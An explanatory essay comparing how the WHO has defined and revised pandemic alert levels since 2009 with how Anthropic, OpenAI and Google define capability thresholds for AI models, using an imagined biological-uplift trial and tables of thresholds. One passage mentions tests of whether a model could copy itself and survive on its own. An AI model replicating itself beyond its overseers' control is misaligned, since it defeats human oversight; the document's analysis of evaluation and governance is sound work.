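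The documented pressure on the WHO in May 2009 was to raise the threshold for a pandemic, although critics in 2010 accused it of lowering the threshold. If the WHO had given in to that pressure, it would have rewritten the criteria during an outbreak so that the outbreak no longer met them. That would have been a clear redefinition after the fact. It would also have been a relaxation, because the WHO would have avoided a declaration that the old text called for.

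On 23 May Sandman advised the WHO to keep its definition of "pandemic" and add new phases for worse pandemics, perhaps a phase 7 and a phase 8. He thought governments were wrong to fear public panic. He worried instead that people would hear the declaration, notice little change in their daily lives and conclude that pandemics were no big deal. The WHO would also have used its highest level on a comparatively mild virus and would have no higher level left to signal a terrible one.

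If the WHO insisted on redefining "pandemic", Sandman wanted it to admit that the outbreak met the old definition. He drafted a statement in which the WHO would first concede that it was due, or even overdue, to declare a pandemic under that definition, and then give the reasons for the change.

Extra phases would have left the old criteria intact, so outsiders could still have checked whether the outbreak met them, but they would not have helped a government that had agreed to buy vaccine at phase 6. Sandman's advice was about what the WHO told the public, and it would not have changed the consequences of phase 6 either. The admission he proposed would have been embarrassing, but it would have made a charge of concealment much harder to sustain.

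### How severe did the virus look at the time?

Governments were asking the WHO to consider the virus's severity, which nobody could yet measure. At a WHO teleconference on 29 April, Mexico reported 26 confirmed cases, seven of them fatal. The United States reported 64 cases and one death, and Canada reported 13 cases, all mild. The same day, modellers at Imperial College London told the WHO in a confidential report that their best guess was that the virus was about as deadly as the 1957 pandemic flu, or perhaps a little worse.

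Even with more cases to study, the severity of the outbreak was still unclear in mid-May. By 18 May Mexico had 3,103 confirmed cases and 68 deaths, while the United States had 5,123 cases and five deaths. Dividing deaths by cases gives about 2.2% for Mexico and 0.1% for the United States. The Mexican figure falls within the WHO's range for the 1918 flu, and the American figure is no higher than the WHO's figure for the 1968 flu. Much of the difference probably came from how many mild cases each country missed, but in May nobody could say how much.

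Alarming evidence continued to arrive. Among 899 patients admitted to hospital in Mexico between late March and 1 June, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. The virus was also affecting young people unusually severely. As late as August, advisers to the American president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of actual deaths. By then, the reviewers noted, the time for ordering vaccine had passed.

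The worldwide death count was just as poor a guide. WSHU's *2009 Flu Pandemic Was 10 Times More Deadly Than Previously Thought* (2013) gives the WHO's final tally and a later estimate from researchers. The National Interest's *Was the Swine Flu Pandemic of 2009 Really a False Alarm?* adds the range from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Figure | Deaths worldwide | Source |
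|---|---|---|
| Known deaths when the WHO declared phase 6 | 144 | Bulatlat |
| Laboratory-confirmed deaths over the whole pandemic | 18,449 | WSHU |
| Estimate from a 2013 study | Up to 203,000, or perhaps twice that with deaths from causes such as heart attacks | WSHU |
| CDC estimate | 151,000 to 575,000 | The National Interest |

The 2013 estimate of 203,000 deaths is about 1,400 times the number confirmed by 11 June 2009, for two reasons. The confirmed count grew roughly 128-fold between the declaration and the end of the pandemic, as the virus reached more people. The estimate is also 11 times the final confirmed count, because most of those who died never had a laboratory test. Chan could not have known either multiplier when she declared the pandemic.

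She did tell the public on 11 June that the data were limited and the scientific uncertainty considerable. But she described the severity as "moderate", a word the WHO had not defined, and the reviewers found that such terms added to the confusion. Gerd Gigerenzer, an expert on risk communication, told Cohen and Carter that the WHO had failed to convey the uncertainty and had no scientific basis for its estimate of two billion likely cases.

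Even in the later estimates, the pandemic's severity depends on the measure used. The number of deaths was within the usual range for seasonal flu. But measured by years of life lost in the United States, which gives more weight to the deaths of young people, the pandemic was at least as serious as a typical flu year and at its worst reached the levels of 1957 and 1968, according to Time's *One Year Later*. A severity condition for phase 6 would have needed to specify which measure to use and how officials should apply it when they knew of only 144 deaths.

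## What did the WHO put in place of the six phases?

On 3 May 2013 the WHO replaced its six phases with four and told governments to stop treating them as instructions. The new scale was simpler, as the Fineberg reviewers had requested in 2011 and Medical Xpress (2013) reported. People had also used the old phase number to judge how worried to be, and some governments had apparently written it into vaccine contracts. The WHO now has separate labels for these purposes.

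| Label | In use since | What it describes | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pandemic phases | 2013 | Worldwide spread of a new flu subtype | Nothing automatic; countries act on their own risk assessments |
| Declaration of a flu pandemic | 2013, as a step separate from the phases | The risk from a flu virus during that spread | Contracts and regulations may take effect |
| Severity assessment | 2017 | Flu activity compared with past seasons | Information for decision-makers |
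| PHEIC | 2007 | An extraordinary event, from any disease, that endangers other countries | Non-binding recommendations to governments |
| Pandemic emergency | 2025 | The gravest kind of PHEIC | Recommendations, and possibly a claim on drug supplies |

### Four phases and no country counts

The WHO replaced the six phases with four in *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management* (2013), which was interim guidance, and kept the four in *Pandemic Influenza Risk Management Guidance* (2017). The interpandemic phase is the time between pandemics. The alert phase begins when someone identifies flu from a new subtype in people. The pandemic phase is the "period of global spread", and the transition phase follows as the risk falls. The WHO drew the four phases as parts of one continuous curve of cases, and after a false alarm, the world can return from the alert phase to the interpandemic phase.

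The WHO dropped the 2009 rule about two countries in one region and a third in another. Officials now judge the phase from laboratory, case and clinical data. This closes a gap that could have left the world at phase 4 with outbreaks on every continent, but outsiders lose a test they could apply themselves. In May 2009 anyone with Japan's case reports could argue that the WHO was late in declaring phase 6. Nobody can argue as precisely about "global spread", and officials who wanted to delay a declaration could do so without changing the definition.

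Two of the old disputes over wording also remain. The pandemic phase requires a new subtype, which the 2009 virus arguably was not. The WHO's 2017 table of past pandemics lists H1N1 for both 1918 and 2009, yet the text beside it calls the 2009 virus a new subtype. The other dispute is about severity. WHO (2013) answered "Yes" when asked whether the new phases took severity into account, but the definition of the pandemic phase mentions spread but not severity. A government facing a mild pandemic could cite either the answer or the definition, depending on which supported its position.

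The WHO released the 2013 text as interim guidance partly because a bird flu virus, H7N9, had begun to infect people. It was the third revision in a row to appear while a worrying new virus was infecting people. The reviewers had asked for this revision two years earlier, so H7N9 cannot have been the original reason for it. But a health agency might have to wait a long time for a year without such a virus in which to revise its flu scale.

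### Separating the label from the action

The WHO's larger reform was to separate the global phases from national decisions, which it said it had "clearly uncoupled". Each government is now supposed to choose its actions by assessing how dangerous the virus is, who is likely to catch it and how well the country could cope. The global phase is only an "average" of the situation in all countries, so during the alert phase one country might be fighting an outbreak while another is still preparing.

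The WHO had concluded that its earlier guidance was "overly rigid". Countries had prepared for a severe pandemic and struggled to adapt to the moderate one that came in 2009. By the WHO's 2017 estimates, the 2009 virus killed about 0.02% of those who fell ill, no more than a hundredth of the 1918 rate.

Uncoupling phases from required actions also gives governments less reason to lobby against declaring a phase, as several did in 2009, and drug companies less to gain from it. Uncoupling an AI company's tiers might have the same effect.

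But the WHO's Director-General can still declare a flu pandemic as a separate step, and the WHO acknowledged in 2013 that a declaration could trigger "legal or contractual agreements". A government that once promised to buy vaccine at phase 6 could now promise to buy it at the declaration, however mild the virus, so the complaint about costly contracts still mostly applies. The criteria for a declaration are also looser than those for phase 6 were. The Director-General may declare a pandemic during worldwide spread, "based on risk assessment and appropriate to the situation".

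Uncoupling means that national action is no longer automatic. Under the 2009 plan, a health official could point to the phase and ask for the money or the school closures that went with it. Now the official has to produce a national risk assessment first and persuade others to act while the evidence is still poor. This is hardest for countries with few epidemiologists. A country can avoid some of the delay by fixing its own triggers in advance, which the WHO suggested for emergency laws. The United States has its own scale, which the CDC divides into two intervals before a pandemic and four during one. The WHO still speeds up the selection of a vaccine virus almost automatically once it has credible evidence that a flu virus can keep spreading between people.

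No flu pandemic has occurred since 2009, so there is no direct evidence that governments respond better under this arrangement.

### Grading severity against past seasons

The 2017 guidance replaced Chan's single word for severity, "moderate", with three indicators. Transmissibility is how easily the virus moves between people, seriousness is how ill it makes them, and impact is the strain on hospitals and other essential services. This lets officials report that a virus spreads fast but makes few people seriously ill, which is roughly what they needed to say in 2009.

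The WHO also warned against relying on the proportion of patients who die, since early figures are likely to be "inaccurate and misleading", as the gap between the Mexican and American figures in May 2009 illustrates. The WHO suggested using the share of known cases that need a ventilator as an early substitute. This can be measured without waiting for deaths, but missing mild cases inflates it too.

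The WHO turned the indicators into a working system called pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA). It was first released in 2017 and updated in 2024 with lessons from COVID-19, according to PAHO's *PISA*. The system now has four indicators, with illness and deaths counted separately from seriousness, according to WHO's *Global Influenza Programme*. A country uses its past records to set thresholds and then places current activity in a category, as described in WHO's *Pandemic influenza severity assessment (PISA)*.

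Suppose a country has weekly hospital admissions for flu from 100 past weeks. It might set one threshold at the level that only 30 of those weeks exceeded and a second at the level that only 10 exceeded. A new week above the second threshold would then get the highest of three grades. *Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment for FluWatch program*, a Canadian study, applies this approach to real data, with thresholds set on the seasons from 2014–15 to 2018–19 and checked against later seasons up to June 2023.

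This is the best answer so far to the charge of fitting a definition to an outbreak, because a country sets the thresholds before it has seen the new virus. It can also practise using them every winter. One weakness is that the grades are still an ordinal scale, so a week slightly worse than a bad winter and a week of the 1918 pandemic could both get the top grade. Another is that in 2017 the WHO reserved the right to add or drop an indicator as a pandemic unfolds. That may be necessary with an unfamiliar virus, but it would let officials change the test after seeing the first results.

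The Director-General can declare a pandemic at any severity grade, and no grade requires a declaration. A critic who objected in 2009 that a mild disease had received the highest label would now have better data on severity, but no rule that ties the label to it.

### The yes-or-no alarm and COVID-19

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) has no levels. The Director-General declares one if an extraordinary event endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The four phases apply only to flu, but a PHEIC can cover any disease, so it was the alarm available to the WHO when a new coronavirus appeared in China.

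The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). It complained of the "restrictive binary nature" of the choice and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a PHEIC on 30 January, when there were about 100 known cases and no deaths outside China. WHO's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm* (2026) describes a PHEIC as the highest alarm available under international law at the time.

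Many governments did little in response to the emergency declaration of 30 January. On 11 March, with more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, Tedros said that COVID-19 could be "characterized as a pandemic" and complained of "alarming levels of inaction". Calling it a pandemic had no legal force. The WHO's procedure for declaring a pandemic covered only influenza, and in February a spokesman had told Reuters that the WHO had no official category for one. Yet much of the public remembers 11 March as the day the WHO declared the pandemic, and few people remember the earlier emergency declaration.

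The familiar word may have prompted governments to act after the technical one had failed to, but cases in Europe were also climbing steeply by then, and Italy had locked down two days earlier. The 41 days between the two announcements are better evidence of what can happen when an alarm has no automatic consequences. That evidence is also imperfect, since nobody knows whether governments with automatic triggers would have obeyed them.

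In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, concluded that the WHO could have declared the emergency about a week earlier and that countries then wasted February 2020. With an intermediate level, the WHO's emergency committee might have agreed on a warning while it was still debating whether to declare an emergency. That level would have done little to make countries act in February unless governments had attached actions to it.

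### Mpox and the Director-General's discretion

In July 2022 the Emergency Committee for mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, split again, with nine members opposing a PHEIC and six favouring one. Tedros declared one on 23 July, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's agreement. The Regulations allow this because the committee only advises the Director-General, who makes the decision.

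The WHO had become more open since 2009, when it kept the names of the committee's members secret. In 2022 it disclosed the split and the arguments on each side. But the vote also shows the limits of a fixed definition. Fifteen experts applied the same text to the same outbreak and reached different conclusions, with no suggestion that anyone had redefined its terms.

The 2022 mpox declaration did little for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the centre of the disease. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'*, reports on an Independent Panel study published in October. Wealthy countries received vaccines after the declaration, while the Congo had none, and a new variant was spreading there by 2023. According to the study's author, Els Torreele, "nobody was really listening" until the WHO declared a second PHEIC in August 2024.

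Helen Clark, who co-chairs the panel, said that by the time anyone declares an emergency "we're already acting too late for so many people". Clark and Torreele want local health care to be funded before an emergency arises, and changing the labels would not provide that money.

### A second level in the treaty

Countries adopted a higher level of alert on 1 June 2024, as an amendment to the International Health Regulations. A "pandemic emergency" is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets all of these conditions:

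- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

Severity is a condition again, though it wasn't one for phase 6 in 2009. The conditions measure it by the strain on hospitals and society, so a disease that killed few of its patients could still qualify by infecting enough people at once. The repeated phrase "high risk" lets the Director-General act before the damage is done, but the treaty doesn't define it with a number, which leaves a great deal to judgment. A decision either way would have been defensible in June 2009, when swine flu wasn't overwhelming health systems worldwide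 but an official worried by the Mexican hospital data could have argued that it was at high risk of doing so.

The main gain is that the WHO can no longer change the wording on its own. In 2009, its staff could edit a web page in an afternoon, and it could publish new phase criteria without a treaty vote. To change the Regulations, member states have to adopt an amendment, and governments then have months in which to reject it. These amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, more than 15 months after their adoption, so a definition rewritten to fit an outbreak would probably take effect after the outbreak had peaked.

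The slow procedure has its own drawback, since a government can opt out. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, partly because it considered their terms vague and broad, and Italy rejected them too. The older text still applies to such countries, and the PHEIC remains their highest alarm. Burci (2026) writes in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* that the United States had started the amendment process, so its rejection was a reversal.

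The new label may also bring back some of the stakes that uncoupling removed. Under the Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that countries adopted in 2025, drug makers that join its sharing scheme would aim to make 20% of their relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency. That would help poorer countries get supplies, but it would also give companies and governments a commercial interest in whether the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency.

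### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

The first test came in May 2026, with an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. On 17 May Tedros declared a PHEIC but ruled that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. He told reporters that this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening the committee, and gave urgency as the reason, according to remarks published by WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

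WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the statement announcing the decision, gives detailed reasons why the outbreak was a PHEIC. It gives none for deciding that this was not a pandemic emergency, so a reader can't tell which of the conditions the outbreak failed to meet. The obvious guess is limited international spread. The WHO had clearly improved since 2009 at showing what it changed. It had reported a confirmed case in Kinshasa that turned out to be negative, and when it corrected the statement the same day, it printed the old sentence beside the new one.

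The WHO then graded its advice by each country's risk, in keeping with the idea of uncoupling. It rated the risk very high for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, high for Uganda and the surrounding region, and low elsewhere, and gave different recommendations for affected countries, their neighbours and the rest. Others still tied their plans to the label. IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026), from the secretariat of an international effort to develop vaccines, treatments and tests within 100 days, counted the 100 days from the day of the declaration.

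By August the committee had "grave concern" about the epidemic's growth in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, though Uganda had reported no new cases since mid-July. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that Tedros again ruled out a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the country by 17 November, and the PHEIC was still in force the next day. The virus had killed almost half of its confirmed patients but remained below the top level, while the far milder flu of 2009 had reached the top of the old scale.

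## What does a capability threshold have to specify?

The treaty definition of a pandemic emergency has four conditions, so anyone can at least ask which ones the 2026 Ebola outbreak failed to meet. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies accepted a similar standard when they promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes the text the companies agreed to: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

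People can judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold only if the company has defined the threshold in enough detail. "The model can help people make biological weapons" is too vague, since a biology textbook might do that too. A usable threshold specifies seven things: the ability, the user, the user's resources, the baseline (what the user could do without the model), the harm, the evidence that would show whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the person or body that decides.

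### An imagined trial

Suppose a company recruits 300 volunteers with undergraduate science degrees and asks them to complete a harmless laboratory exercise about as difficult as producing a known biological agent. A third of them may use only tools that existed in 2021, a third get the best AI model already on the market, and a third get the company's new model with its safeguards switched off.

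| Tools | Successes out of 100 | Lead of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 4 | 18 points |
| Best AI model on the market | 16 | 6 points |
| The new model | 22 | – |

The model's uplift is how much it adds to what people could do without it. That uplift is three times as large when measured against the 2021 tools as against the rival model, so a company that hasn't named its baseline can report whichever figure it prefers.

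The exercise covers only production, but an attacker would also have to obtain materials and release the agent. If a threshold doesn't name the steps it covers, the company can answer a worrying result on one step by pointing to another where the model is no help. A threshold also has to specify how much help counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's threshold for novices leaves unclear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of them (one in 10,000) or 100%.

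The result can also depend on who the volunteers are. If the company had recruited experienced virologists, perhaps 80 in 100 would have succeeded whichever tool they used, and the uplift would have been close to zero. A company that hasn't specified the type of user in advance can pick the group that makes its model look harmless.

Resources are easy to overlook because the company supplies them. Its volunteers worked in an equipped laboratory and didn't need to hide what they were doing. Few attackers could arrange those conditions, but an attacker might have a year to work or money to hire help. None of the weapons thresholds discussed below sets a time limit.

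A capability threshold has to specify how severe the harm is, because that determines which chemical or biological agents count. Volunteers might do equally well on an exercise modelled on a poison that could kill ten people and on one modelled on a virus that could kill a million, so their success rate alone doesn't show how much harm could result.

The threshold also has to specify a standard of evidence and name who decides whether 22 successes meet it. Without that standard, the company can call the trial inconclusive and order another one. If no judge is named, staff who disagree about the result don't know whose decision is final.

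### The thresholds side by side

The table shows the current thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. "Partly" means the company mentions the part but leaves an important piece of it unspecified.

| Part | Anthropic, known weapons | Anthropic, new weapons | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Yes: significant help to create or obtain weapons and deploy them | Yes: replacing scarce experts, from design to deployment | Yes: meaningful help to create known threats | Yes: enabling an expert to develop a new threat, or making a biological threat without human help | Partly: uplift in "reference scenarios" |
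| User | Yes: people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Yes: a team that includes recent PhDs from top programmes | Yes: anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Yes: an expert, or nobody | Partly: "low to medium resourced actors", skill not given |
| Resources | No | Yes: millions of dollars | No | No | Partly: "low to medium" |
| Baseline | No | Yes: the best AI models of 2023 | Yes: tools available in 2021 | No | Yes: no generative AI |
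| Harm | Partly: "catastrophic damages" | Yes: comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Yes: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes: potentially millions of deaths | Partly: "severe", no figure |
| Evidence | Partly: a reasoned case, with no fixed test | Same | Partly: evaluations and expert judgment | Same | Partly: evaluations and expert judgment |
| Judge | Yes: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Same | Yes: company leaders, advised by an internal group | Same | Partly: "appropriate governance function" |

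Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most complete of the five, mainly because of its footnotes. The footnotes give a rough number for the scarce experts that the model would have to replace, with "hundreds" as an example. But Anthropic gives no baseline for its threshold for known weapons, which is the one that applies to the novices in the trial.

Google's threshold would be the hardest for outsiders to apply, because the company measures uplift in reference scenarios that its framework doesn't describe. Google has a fair reason to keep the scenarios private, since a detailed account of a plausible attack could help an attacker. But it could publish a figure for "severe" harm without that risk, as OpenAI does.

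The thresholds also differ in scope. Google's CBRN threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Anthropic's pair leaves out the last two. OpenAI keeps nuclear and radiological weapons outside its tiers, as a subject for further research. It also plans to use its biological tests as indicators for chemistry, so a model that was unusually strong in chemistry could reach High without any test revealing it.

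All three companies judge their own models. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google's April 2026 update improved its framework but left it reliant on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. The same is largely true of the other two, though OpenAI has a board committee that oversees its leaders' decisions on safeguards.

### One result, three answers

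Under OpenAI's wording, the new model probably reaches High. The volunteers are novices in the company's sense, the exercise represents a known threat, and the comparison group used tools from 2021. The success rate rose from 4% to 22%, which most people would call meaningful. A critic could still object that 78 of the 100 volunteers failed.

Google's threshold requires uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". To calculate expected harm from a success rate, the company would need to know how many people will attempt an attack and how much damage each success would do. Suppose one group a year attempts an attack, and a successful attack kills 5,000 people. An 18-point increase in the success rate then adds 900 expected deaths a year (0.18 × 5,000). Under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, each successful attack is severe, but the yearly expected increase isn't. Google's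 phrase could refer to either, so whether the model crosses the threshold depends on which one Google means.

It is unclear whether the model meets Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. Compared with the 2021 tools, the model made success more than five times as likely, which looks like significant help. Compared with the best model on the market, it raised the success rate from 16% to 22%, which may not be significant. The trial also left out deployment, which Anthropic's threshold includes. Meeting the threshold would change little at Anthropic, because the company already plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for this kind of threat.

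The same results therefore probably meet one threshold, meet or miss another depending on how one phrase is read, and give no clear answer on a third. More volunteers wouldn't resolve this, because the disagreement comes from the definitions. The trial also can't show whether the model has reached the higher thresholds at Anthropic or OpenAI, which concern new weapons, expert users and machines that work without people.

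### Tests fixed in advance, or a case made at the time

A trial with 300 people is slow and expensive, so a company will look for cheaper tests. It can name those tests and their pass marks before it builds the model, or wait until the model is built and argue from whatever evidence it has.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, used a fixed set of tasks to test whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own. A model reached the threshold if it could do half of the tasks, and a task counted if the model passed it in 10% of attempts. The low pass rate was sensible because a model that fails can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

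But the rule could give odd results. Suppose that, out of ten tasks, one model completes each of five 10% of the time and never completes the rest, averaging 5%. Another completes four tasks every time and each of the other six 9% of the time, averaging about 45%. Only the first model reaches the threshold, though most people would worry more about the second.

By October 2024, Anthropic staff had replaced the tasks listed in the test, which the company called placeholders. The company believed the new tasks were a stronger check on its standard of work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It had not updated the policy first, and it later listed this among the cases where it had fallen short of the letter of its own rules. The new tasks may well have been better, but outsiders could no longer check the company's result against the published test.

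A test's score also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, so naming the tasks doesn't fully define the test. The 2023 policy had rules for this effort too, such as a set share of computing power to use on it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it judged it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. That year it replaced the specific rules with a general requirement to match the effort an attacker would probably make.

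Anthropic gave two good reasons for dropping fixed tests altogether in 2024. Such tests could miss new risks or set off an alarm well before the real danger. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve each one in advance. A test can also become too easy to be useful, as happened with Anthropic's automated research threshold in early 2026. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate one model from the next. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

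Fixed tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that inadequate benchmarks create a false sense of security about biological weapons. They also object to assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can do more laboratory work than experts might expect, but it is limited evidence about biology because growing a virus takes different skills.

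A reasoned case avoids some of these problems because it can draw on every kind of evidence, including evidence nobody had thought of when the company wrote the policy. It also gives a company room to argue for the answer it wants. Suppose the company in the example wants to release its model without expensive safeguards. It could truthfully write that 78% of volunteers failed, that the volunteers had a better laboratory than any terrorist would, that the exercise didn't involve a real agent, and that a rival's model was almost as helpful. Anthropic acknowledges part of the difficulty when it writes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

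A capability threshold has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. With 100 volunteers in each group, the usual 95% margin of error puts the new model's lead over the 2021 tools between about 9 and 27 points, and its lead over the rival model between about minus 5 and plus 17. A company that acts only on demonstrated uplift could treat the second result as no finding, but one that has to rule out an increase of, say, ten points would have to act, because the range extends to 17.

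Companies have sometimes applied the stricter standard, as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls on Astra before concluding that the model met the threshold. Several developers have also added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

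It is probably better for a company to fix the user, the baseline, the harm and the response to an inconclusive result years ahead, and to choose the tests when it needs them. The first four can be fixed early because they don't depend on how fast AI improves. People could still argue selectively, but they would have fewer easy ways to do so. For instance, the company in the example couldn't cite its rival's model if it had already committed to a 2021 baseline.

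### When the baseline moves

Suppose each new release helps six more volunteers in every 100 than the one before, and a company's threshold is an uplift of ten percentage points.

| Tools | Successes out of 100 | Gain over the previous row | Gain over 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 4 | – | – |
| First release | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Second release | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| Third release | 22 | 6 | 18 |
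| Fourth release | 28 | 6 | 24 |

The second release crosses the threshold when measured against 2021, but no release crosses it when each is measured against the best model already available. This is true even though novices have become seven times as likely to succeed, because each release raises the baseline for the next. A company can keep releasing models this way indefinitely without changing the wording of its threshold.

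OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (for new weapons) avoid this by comparing with a fixed point in the past, but that comparison gets harder to make every year. By late 2026, volunteers may have used chatbots for years and learned some of their science from one, and a company can't undo that learning by taking away their AI tools for a week. Google's baseline is also ambiguous, because the company doesn't specify whether specialised biology software built on generative AI would count.

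There is also a serious argument for comparing a new model with what is already available. If an attacker can get most of the same help from a rival's model, withholding the new one prevents little harm, and its safeguards may hinder legitimate researchers. In the example, withholding the third release would reduce a novice's chance of success from 22% to 16%, not to 4%. That 6-point difference is the marginal risk, and it is the relevant figure for a company that wants to know what its own decision will change. Raman and colleagues also recommend judging increases in risk against appropriate base cases, but the dispute is over which base case to use.

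The argument fails when every company uses it. Suppose five companies have equally capable models on the market. Each can correctly say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because the other four would remain. Yet the five models together have raised the success rate far above its 2021 level, and no company attributes the increase to its own model in its assessment.

The argument is also stronger for rival models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have been published, because anyone can keep a copy and the help these models give is permanently available. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can add filters or withdraw it at any time, so a company that includes such a model in the baseline is assuming that the rival's current policy will last.

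Even if a threshold uses a fixed baseline, marginal comparison can still affect what a developer does once a model crosses it. Google compares its model with other public ones when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may also lower the security it recommends for a model if similar public models have weaker protection. In the example, Google could determine that the third release had crossed its threshold and then decide that, given the rival's 16%, the release added little risk.

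Anthropic also allows marginal arguments, with conditions. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and uses a marginal argument to justify going ahead, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to what others have already released. A reader would then see both figures from the example, the 18 points and the 6. The weakness is that Anthropic decides how large a role the marginal argument played.

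Marginal comparison does less damage when a company uses it to choose its response to a crossed threshold than when it uses it to define the threshold. A company that uses it only to choose the response still has to record that its model is dangerous by the original standard and defend doing less about it.

### Do dangers come in levels?

Each release in the sequence above adds the same six points, so nothing in it marks where one level ends and the next begins. A line at ten points falls between the first and second releases only because someone put it there.

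Anthropic had committed to defining the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. That commitment assumed that dangerous abilities would arrive in groups and in a predictable order. In 2025 Anthropic said it had dropped the commitment because thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. It agreed instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it moved to stronger safeguards.

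Models also won't necessarily gain abilities in order of how much harm they could cause. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons describes a worse outcome than its threshold for known ones, but a model might reach the new-weapons threshold first. A skilled team with a laboratory may need only good ideas to develop a new weapon, and a model can put those in writing. Helping a novice make a known weapon may require noticing a contaminated sample, which is harder to do through chat. A company that expects models to reach the tiers in numerical order could look for the more dangerous ability too late.

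One argument on the other side is that some barriers give way fairly suddenly. If only a few hundred people in the world can do a certain job, a model that replaces them removes the main obstacle for every well-funded group at once. Tasks with many steps behave similarly. If a project has ten steps and fails when any one of them fails, a 70% chance of success at each step gives the whole project about a 3% chance. At 90% per step the project's chance is 35%, and at 99% it is about 90%. Steady progress on the individual steps therefore makes the danger rise steeply, though there is still no natural place to draw a line.

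The other, practical argument is that a company can't adjust its security a little after every test. It has to hire people, rebuild systems and retrain staff, so it adds safeguards in packages even if the danger grows gradually. Levels make more sense as a description of these packages, and Anthropic now uses the term ASL this way.

If levels describe responses, a framework needs only as many tiers as it has distinct responses. The Fineberg reviewers criticised the WHO's six-phase system for having more phases than distinct responses. Google DeepMind's (2025) tracked and critical levels do require different responses, although the company already applies some safeguards before a model reaches any critical threshold. Only at the critical level must staff supplement their risk assessment with a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable). OpenAI's two tiers for biology differ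 more, because a Critical model requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

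## How have AI companies changed their thresholds since 2023?

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the final five months. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026. Google DeepMind published its first version in May 2024 and has since made its definitions more precise and added a lower rank of threshold. The companies loosened some rules and tightened others, often in the same document, so the number of revisions doesn't show whether a framework has become stricter or looser.

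In the tables below, a change is "looser" if some model would face fewer demands under the new text than under the old, and "tighter" if some model would face more.

### Anthropic's changes, version by version

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an entry for every version, usually with reasons for the changes. A dash means that Anthropic didn't give the information in the changelog.

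| Date | Change | Effect | How near models were | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Reaching the autonomy threshold triggers more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Consequence, looser | Below the harmful thresholds | Abilities at that level didn't call for ASL-3 |
| October 2024 | A reasoned case replaces fixed tests | Test, could go either way | Same | Fixed tests could miss risks or be too cautious |
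| October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of every three | Test, looser | Same | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing |
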